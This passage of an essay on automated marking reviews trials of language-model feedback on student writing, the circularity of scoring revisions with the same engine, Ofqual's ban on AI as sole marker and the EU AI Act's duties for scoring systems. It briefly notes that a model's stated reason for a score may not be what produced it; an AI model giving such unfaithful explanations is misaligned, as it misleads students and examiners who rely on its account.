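Many studies of automated feedback measure improvement with the same engine that produced the feedback. This is circular, because students may learn to raise their scores without improving the skill the scores are supposed to measure.

The machine that seemed to reward the phrase "in all directions" on the gas question shows how this could happen. Suppose a student gets feedback to describe how the particles move, and adds "they go in all directions" to an answer about balloons. The score rises and the researchers record an improvement, but a human marker might see no new understanding. This problem could partly explain the higher scores for revisions in the HASbot studies. The separate test that students took before and after the unit is less likely to have this problem, because they didn't practise its questions with the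 engine's feedback.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a large randomised trial, illustrates the problem with a modern language model. The trial included 354 students in an introductory economics course with two essay assignments. Eleven teaching assistants commented on the drafts. For half the students, the assistants could use, edit or ignore comments suggested by GPT-4o, which judged the drafts on each item of a detailed rubric. The other half got feedback the assistants wrote without AI. The two halves switched conditions for the second essay.

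The average essay score rose from 47% on the draft to 69% on the revision with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated the advantage of the suggestions at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items (an effect of 0.50 standard deviations).

GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions. Lu and colleagues argue that models mainly favour text they have generated themselves, whereas students wrote these essays. This only partly addresses the risk of bias, because the comments tell students which items the model marked as missing. Students will therefore revise their essays to include what the model checks for, even where it checks for the wrong things.

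An expert checked 60 of the essays and agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the 2,100 individual judgements. The scores were therefore reasonable overall, but the errors could have favoured one condition. The teaching assistants' final judgements matched the model's 88.7% of the time, but this is less reassuring because the assistants had seen the model's judgements first.

The check would have been better if the expert had marked revisions from both conditions without knowing which was which. The 60 essays took more than 13 hours, so 200 would have taken about 43. That seems a modest amount of work to remove the main doubt about the trial's best result.

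### Better revisions and later tests

Even if the revisions were better, students might have followed the comments without learning much. Lu and colleagues tested for learning with a quiz after each assignment. People who didn't know the students' conditions graded the quizzes, and the scores did not differ significantly between conditions.

The statistical comparison holds the quality of the final essay constant, so it would leave out any learning that came from AI feedback improving students' revisions. But that benefit would be tiny. In the same analysis, an essay score 5 points higher was associated with a quiz score only 0.45 points higher. Adding that to the estimated effect of −0.7 points still leaves a result close to zero.

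The unadjusted quiz averages were 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without, but the different mix of first and second quizzes in the two conditions would alone produce a gap of about 3 points. Scores on the second quiz were about 35 points lower than on the first, and the second quiz made up a smaller share of the quizzes in the AI condition.

The quiz was also optional. About 77% of students took it after AI-assisted feedback and 85% after ordinary feedback, so the two groups of quiz-takers may not have been fully comparable. Lu and colleagues suggest that students needed more practice, since each essay gave them only about one chance to use each idea. This explanation is plausible and would apply to most studies in which students revise a single answer.

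Other trials show a similar need to separate revision from learning. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial with 459 tenth graders learning English. Feedback from a language model improved their revised essays by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no feedback, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The paper also describes a trial with 269 trainee teachers. Some got feedback from GPT-4 on their own answers, while others all got the same expert-written explanation. According to *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), the personalised feedback led to better writing, and the trainees spent longer reading it. But the expert hadn't responded to individual answers, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 gives better personal feedback than a teacher.

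The 2025 paper found benefits for learners who chose to use the feedback. These learners may have been more motivated than the others, so the result is harder to interpret than one from a randomised comparison. Still, it suggests that a trial could find a small average effect because many students never read the messages.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, found that students learned as much from a language model's feedback as from educators' feedback. This is more encouraging than a gain over no feedback, because most students would otherwise want good feedback from a teacher. The students preferred the model's feedback but did not learn more from it, which suggests that students' opinions are a poor substitute for a test.

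These results make it reasonable to expect automated feedback to improve revisions. The evidence that it helps students do better later, when they no longer have it, is much weaker. The trials in economics, English and teacher training also did not test feedback based on a learning progression.

### Which limits language models remove

HASbot and the first carts engine used supervised models, which learn from answers that people have already scored. Kaldaras and colleagues estimate that such a model typically needs about 1,000 scored answers. Since each question usually needs its own model, a course with 20 questions would need around 20,000. If a teacher replaced the carts with balloons, the developers might have to collect and score another 1,000.

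Prompted language models don't need these training answers, which removes the largest obstacle to giving feedback throughout a course. Developers still need some human-scored answers to check the models.

Each question also needs a rubric, and language models may be able to help write it. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, Xia, Yuruk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn a general learning progression for evidence-based explanations into a rubric for a question about four gases. Students had to use a table of the gases' properties to decide which two could be the same. GPT-5.1 then wrote feedback on 207 answers twice, first using its own rubric and then using an expert-written one.

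People rated the two sets of messages on ten qualities, such as scientific accuracy, tone and whether the student could act on them. The average ratings were at least 1.53 out of 2 and did not differ statistically significantly between the sets. The raters found no scientific errors in any of the 414 messages. This is good evidence that using a general progression can avoid much of the work of writing rubrics, at least for this question.

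However, the ratings were so high that they could easily fail to reflect a difference that matters to students. One student wrote that gases A and B could be the same because they shared properties. Both feedback messages pointed out that A and B differ in the table. The message based on the experts' rubric then had a question about which gases did match, whereas the question in the other message was only about A and B. A student could answer that second question correctly without looking for the right pair. Both messages still got full marks. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether students learned from the feedback.

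Language models may be most useful for students at lower levels. Kaldaras and colleagues found that advanced answers tend to resemble each other, so a supervised model can score them and select a prewritten message. This only works if the model was trained on enough advanced answers, and the first carts engine was not. Less advanced students express themselves in many more ways, often without standard scientific terms, so a prewritten message may not fit what they meant even if the score is right.

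A model can also flag answers it can't interpret reliably. *An AI Framework for Identifying Uncertainty and Weaknesses in Written Responses*, presented in April 2026, tested this on answers from 837 middle school and 90 primary school students. Average scoring accuracy was 86%, and the method worked particularly well on vague or inconsistent answers. For those, it might be better to ask the student what they meant than to give advice based on a guess.

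In 2024, Kaldaras and colleagues found that feedback from generative AI was usually too long and often didn't address the ideas in the progression. The 2026 results suggest that careful instructions can largely fix this. When Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to be brief, identify the missing idea and suggest a next step, most of its messages were short and relevant. But brief, accurate feedback may not be enough to help students. In a randomised mathematics experiment comparing short, long and emotionally supportive messages from GPT-4o, only the supportive ones consistently helped students on later problems.

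### What teachers did with automated reports

Some next steps, such as a class experiment or a discussion between students who disagree, need a teacher. *Realizing the Potential of Automatically Scored Three-Dimensional Assessment*, also presented in April 2026, describes how six middle school science teachers used a platform called PASTA. Each teacher gave students two to four written tasks about substances or chemical reactions. PASTA scored the answers, reported the results and offered teaching activities to choose from. The researchers then watched the lessons and surveyed the teachers.

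The teachers found the reports useful, especially the overview of the whole class. Most chose a demonstration or a hands-on activity. One had been teaching claims, evidence and reasoning all year and noticed from the tasks that students still struggled with reasoning. The study shows that teachers can turn automated results into lessons, but it doesn't report whether the students' reasoning improved afterwards. Six teachers are too few to show how many others would use the reports this way.

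A whole-class activity is easier to organise than separate help for 25 students, but it may not suit those who are ahead or behind. Inq-ITS alerts teachers during the lesson about which students need help and with what skill. A teacher can then respond while the student is still working, if few students need help at once.

Kaldaras and colleagues found that teachers needed training to use a progression. In the training sessions, teachers looked at real student answers and discussed how to adapt their lessons to move students up a level. Without such training, a report that a student is at "level 1" may be no more useful than a mark of 1 out of 3.

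Automated suggestions won't necessarily reduce teachers' marking time either, even if they lead to better feedback. The economics teaching assistants spent about as long on each essay with GPT-4o's suggestions as without them, but their feedback averaged 286 words per essay instead of 157. They reported that the suggestions helped them notice errors they had missed and understand the rubric better. Students' revisions also improved more when the assistants adopted more of the suggested criticisms.

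## Rules for AI marking in England and the European Union

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, deals mostly with high-stakes scores rather than feedback to learners. It oversees about 240 awarding organisations (exam boards and other bodies that grant qualifications), which together issue around 11 million certificates a year. These include GCSEs and A levels, which students usually take at 16 and 18.

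Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker of work for a regulated qualification, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves. It told awarding organisations this in September 2023, and Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons: its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marking could be unfair to students if it is biased, inaccurate or opaque. The first reason is largely a matter of definition. The awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person" who judges what a learner has achieved. Software therefore can't be an assessor under those rules.

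Awarding organisations may still use AI to check human marking. They may also use software that applies fixed rules written by experts, because Ofqual uses the term "AI" only for adaptive, autonomous systems. Under that definition, Texas's automatic zeros for essays of eight words or fewer probably wouldn't count as AI marking, even though no human reads them.

Ofqual replaced its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026 with one that puts more weight on innovation and growth. Ofqual describes its approach as unchanged in its notice about the update, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, so the ban remains. Awarding organisations and software companies are working within it. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* lets assessors in colleges and training centres use AI to help with marking but holds them fully accountable for the marks. RM,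 which sells exam software, describes proof-of-concept projects that combined AI marking with human involvement in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*. RM gives no error rates, so the projects are better evidence of demand for AI marking than of its accuracy.

### Ways to combine AI with human markers

Ofqual's most detailed reasoning is in *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper by one of its researchers. The paper compares five arrangements.

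| Arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| AI marks everything and people check a sample | The exam board has to prove that the marks are valid, and experts don't agree on what would be enough proof |
| AI marks everything and a person reviews every mark | It saves no work, and reviewers may simply accept the AI's mark |
| AI and a person mark separately, and large differences go to a reviewer | The reviewer has to know the typical mistakes of both |
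| AI marks most answers and people mark those it flags | Different students' answers are in effect marked by slightly different criteria |
| AI marks some skills and people mark others | Students may get credit twice for the same thing |

The first and fourth arrangements would break the current rule because they leave many students with a mark that no person has given. Texas uses the fourth. The third is the safest legally if the human mark stands unless a reviewer changes it. It resembles the old GRE rule, which used e-rater's score only as a check. The rule is less clear about the other two, partly because Williamson sometimes says that AI may not be the "sole" marker and sometimes that it may not be the "sole or primary" one.

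Having a person approve each mark may not be enough either. Williamson cites a legal argument that if people approve whatever the AI produces without checking it, the AI is still making the decision. People are also often worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of it is right. If an engine gets 95 marks in 100 right, a reviewer may well have stopped reading the answers closely by the end of a long day. Marking separately avoids this problem because the person has to reach a mark before seeing the AI's.

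### Why agreement with human marks isn't enough

Williamson lists four claims an exam board might make about an engine's marks: that they predict what a human marker would give, that they complement human marks by measuring some things better and others worse, that they replicate human marking, including its flaws, or that they improve on it. On its own, agreement with human marks supports only the first claim.

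Two people usually disagree about an essay because of one marker's idiosyncrasy, which doesn't affect students marked by other people. When an engine disagrees with a person, part of the difference may be systematic, as with the invented engine B. Williamson cites Paul Newton, an assessment researcher, who suggests that the public tolerates random error better than bias because exams exist to replace favouritism. Newton calls random error "almost fair by definition", which seems too generous, since a student can still lose a university place because of a careless marker. But his suggestion helps explain why a regulator might reject an engine whose average error is no larger than a person's.

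Ofqual's Condition H5.2 requires a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work. Williamson points out that an opaque engine might be leaving out the second half of an answer without anybody knowing. Testers could check this fairly easily by deleting the second half of several hundred good answers and seeing whether the marks fall. It would be much harder to show that the engine uses the second half in the right way.

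The working paper is weaker on how good AI marking has become. The judgements it quotes from other researchers come mostly from studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 has since done considerably better on handwritten physics scripts. Williamson also argues that current models can't exercise academic judgement because they lack real understanding. Philosophers dispute what understanding requires, and she accepts that the usual methods of validating scores don't depend on it. Her conclusion that an exam board needs evidence about its own questions and students would hold without the argument about understanding.

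Such evidence is difficult to collect in England, where most students still write by hand. Exam boards also write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, whereas the charged carts engine needed more than 1,000 scored answers to a single question. A board could have people mark the first few thousand scripts and train an engine on those, much as Texas retrained its engine on live answers, but it would have to do so within a short marking season.

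### Explanations, accountability and appeals

Williamson considers four responses to the opacity of modern engines:

- Exam boards could use only engines whose workings an expert can follow.
- They could accept partial explanations. Ferrara and Qunbar, two assessment researchers, propose treating scores as valid if a significant portion of the engine's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and the scores are at least as accurate as human ones.
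- They could use statistical tools to estimate which words influenced a mark. These tools can be misleading about what actually caused it.
- They could design the exam and the engine together, using evidence-centred design, so that experts decide in advance what in an answer should earn marks.

The last option best fits the argument that separate scoring categories make errors traceable. It also requires the most preparation, a serious drawback for an exam that uses each question once.

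British AI policy includes "contestability and redress" among its five principles, and students in England can already ask for a review of their marks. Williamson writes little about how appeals against an AI's mark would work, but she raises a question that anyone designing an appeals system would have to answer. If an exam board finds a wrong mark and can't explain it, does it have to re-mark everybody's work? If it knows the cause, it can re-mark only the affected answers. In Massachusetts, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had faulty scores. A state that couldn't identify the faulty ones might have to reread all 750,000.

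Even a targeted re-mark has a drawback, because people would have marked some students' answers and an engine the rest. Williamson also insists that an exam board should settle in advance who is accountable for the final mark. Otherwise, when a student appeals, the software company that supplied the engine and the board that relied on it could each hold the other responsible.

### What the EU AI Act covers

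The European Union regulates AI scoring through a general law, the AI Act of 2024. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which include deciding who gets into a school or university and evaluating learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that provide them and the institutions that use them have extra duties.

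So the Act covers much more than exams. A system like HASbot, which scores a student's argument and suggests what to revise, would probably count as high-risk in a European school, whereas Ofqual's ban applies only to qualifications. One justification for this part of the Act is that small errors add up if an engine keeps sending the same students to easier work. The harm from a single bad suggestion is a weaker justification, since a student can ignore it or a teacher can correct it.

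The Act exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that only prepare for a human assessment or look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. Its preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern, which is close to the use of AI that Ofqual favours. However, under the EU AI Act's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, and a provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons. Software that tracks a student's level over a year may well count as profiling.

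Responsibility can also shift to the institution. The software company Secure Privacy's guide *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* explains that anyone who turns a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, with the duties that brings. A university that writes its own prompt for marking essays with a chatbot could therefore become a provider. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's draft guidance would let the chatbot's maker stay out of the high-risk rules by consistently excluding such uses in its contracts and marketing.

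The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for education is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also mentions a grace period for some older systems. In May, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines won't be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines, on risk management and the other requirements, as due in July.

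### What each duty would reveal about a wrong score

Suppose a European student answers the dye question with "the water bits get jumpier when it's hot and knock the colour about". The answer deserves 2 points, but the engine gives it 1. The table covers the Act's main duties.

| Duty | What the law requires, in brief | What it could reveal about the lost point |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, test for them and reduce them | Whether the provider had considered unusual wording |
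| Data quality | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | Whether the training answers included wording like this, and how people had scored it |
| Technical documentation | Describe the system's design and how the provider tested it | How the engine scores answers in general |
| Records | Log events automatically while the system runs | When the engine scored the answer, and possibly which version did so |
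| Information for users | Tell the school or exam board about accuracy, limits and known risks | Whether students like this one tend to score too low |
| Human oversight | Enable a competent person to interpret and override the results | The error itself, if that person reads the answer |
| Accuracy | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, declare it and resist manipulation | How common errors are overall |

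Human oversight is the only duty that would directly catch the error, and only if somebody reads this particular answer. The other duties make a problem easier to investigate once someone suspects it. For instance, an investigator who saw in the data records that almost every training answer used the word "particles" would have a good idea where to look.

Providers could keep much more useful records than the Act requires. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for scoring engines. A provider could keep each answer's category scores and the exact version of the engine, or little more than the time and the total score. If the engine uses a language model, the log also needs to include the original output, because running the same answer again may give a different score.

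The duty on accuracy has a similar gap, since the providers of the invented engines A and B could truthfully declare the same kappa, although only B penalised unusual wording. The data and information duties should help, since they require providers to consider how the system performs for particular groups. But most schools don't record which students write in an unusual way. For most high-risk uses, including education, providers also assess their own compliance, so an outside expert may never look for such a group.

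### Four meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparent AI marking can mean at least four things. For the student who wrote "jumpier", they would look like this:

1. Disclosure that AI was used is a line on the results page: "An automated engine marked this answer."
2. Documentation of the system is a file that describes the engine's design, its training answers and its error rates.
3. An explanation of one score is a statement such as "You lost a point because you did not explain the effect of heat."
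4. A record of which scoring category failed shows that the engine recorded "no" for "heat makes the particles move faster" and that an examiner, on review, recorded "yes".

The first is easy to provide and gives the student a reason to recheck the score, but it contains nothing that would help to correct it. The second helps regulators and researchers judge whether the engine is fit for use, but it offers almost nothing to a student disputing one answer.

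Most students would want the third, but it is the easiest to fake, because the reason a language model generates may not be what produced the score. A student who reads that they "did not explain the effect of heat" might believe it and ask nothing further.

The fourth is less friendly to read but easier to act on, because an examiner can restore the point and then search for other answers that lost it in the same way. A person has to review the answer to produce it, because the engine records only a "no".

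The EU Act requires the first of these from institutions that use high-risk systems to make or assist with decisions about people, and the second from providers. It requires part of the third, because anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An exam board might meet that requirement by explaining that an engine gave the mark and that the mark was below the pass level. The Act does not require the fourth. British policy distinguishes transparency, meaning information about how and why an AI system is in use, from explainability, meaning access to how it makes decisions. Neither definition mentions scoring categories. Williamson notes that the right amount of explanation may differ for regulators, designers and students.

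### Are strict rules worth it?

The companies and exam bodies that want faster change point to the faults of human marking. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues that examiners know fatigue, inconsistency and drifting standards well, and that AI should be judged by whether it improves the whole process. It cites a project in which AI marks matched moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses. Answers the AI marked with low confidence went to people. The result is encouraging, but the association doesn't describe who wrote the rest of the responses, where the marks didn't match, or how large the errors were.

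In England, a second marker usually checks a script only if the exam board selects it for quality control or someone queries the result, because double marking everything would take too long and cost too much. A student may therefore get a mark from one tired person whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Some philosophers conclude that critics hold AI to a double standard, since people can't fully explain their judgements either.

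Williamson describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that important human decisions don't rest on one person's mind. Examiners train together, follow a shared mark scheme and have their marking monitored, all to catch individual failings. The reply is only partly convincing, because an exam board could also monitor a scoring engine, and could test it on far more answers than any examiner would have the patience to mark. But existing checks suit human errors, and boards have much less experience with the odd mistakes of language models.

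Complying with strict rules also takes money and time. A small company that makes a feedback tool for science lessons has many of the same EU duties as a company that supplies an engine for marking national exams. Delay also harms students, because faster marking could mean earlier results and more feedback.

The best argument for caution in high-stakes exams is that a fault in a single engine could affect every candidate in the country in the same direction, whereas a careless examiner affects only the scripts they mark. Williamson cites an ETS study in which GPT-4o was better at predicting the ethnicity of an essay's writer than at predicting its score, and the researchers couldn't tell which aspects of the essays caused the unfairness they found. Mistakes may also be hard to reverse. Many examiners are teachers who mark for part of the year, and if exam boards stopped employing them, there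 might not be enough trained people to take over when an engine failed.

Public trust is another reason to go slowly. In *Ofqual boss* (Bauckham, 2026), written for the education magazine Tes, Ofqual's chief regulator argues that students expect trained examiners to mark their work. Williamson recalls the strong public reaction when England changed how it awarded grades during the pandemic. But expectations can change, and they are a weaker reason for a permanent ban than evidence of unfair marks.

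Ofqual's ban seems reasonable for now, particularly for long essays on new questions. Its weakness is that it depends on whether a person gave the mark, not on how often the marks are wrong. It would forbid an engine that made half as many errors as examiners, and it might allow a poor one if a person approved every mark without much thought. Under the present rules, exam boards could already gather evidence for a better rule by running engines alongside examiners on live scripts, with only the human marks counting. Senior examiners would then judge the disagreements without knowing which mark came from the machine.
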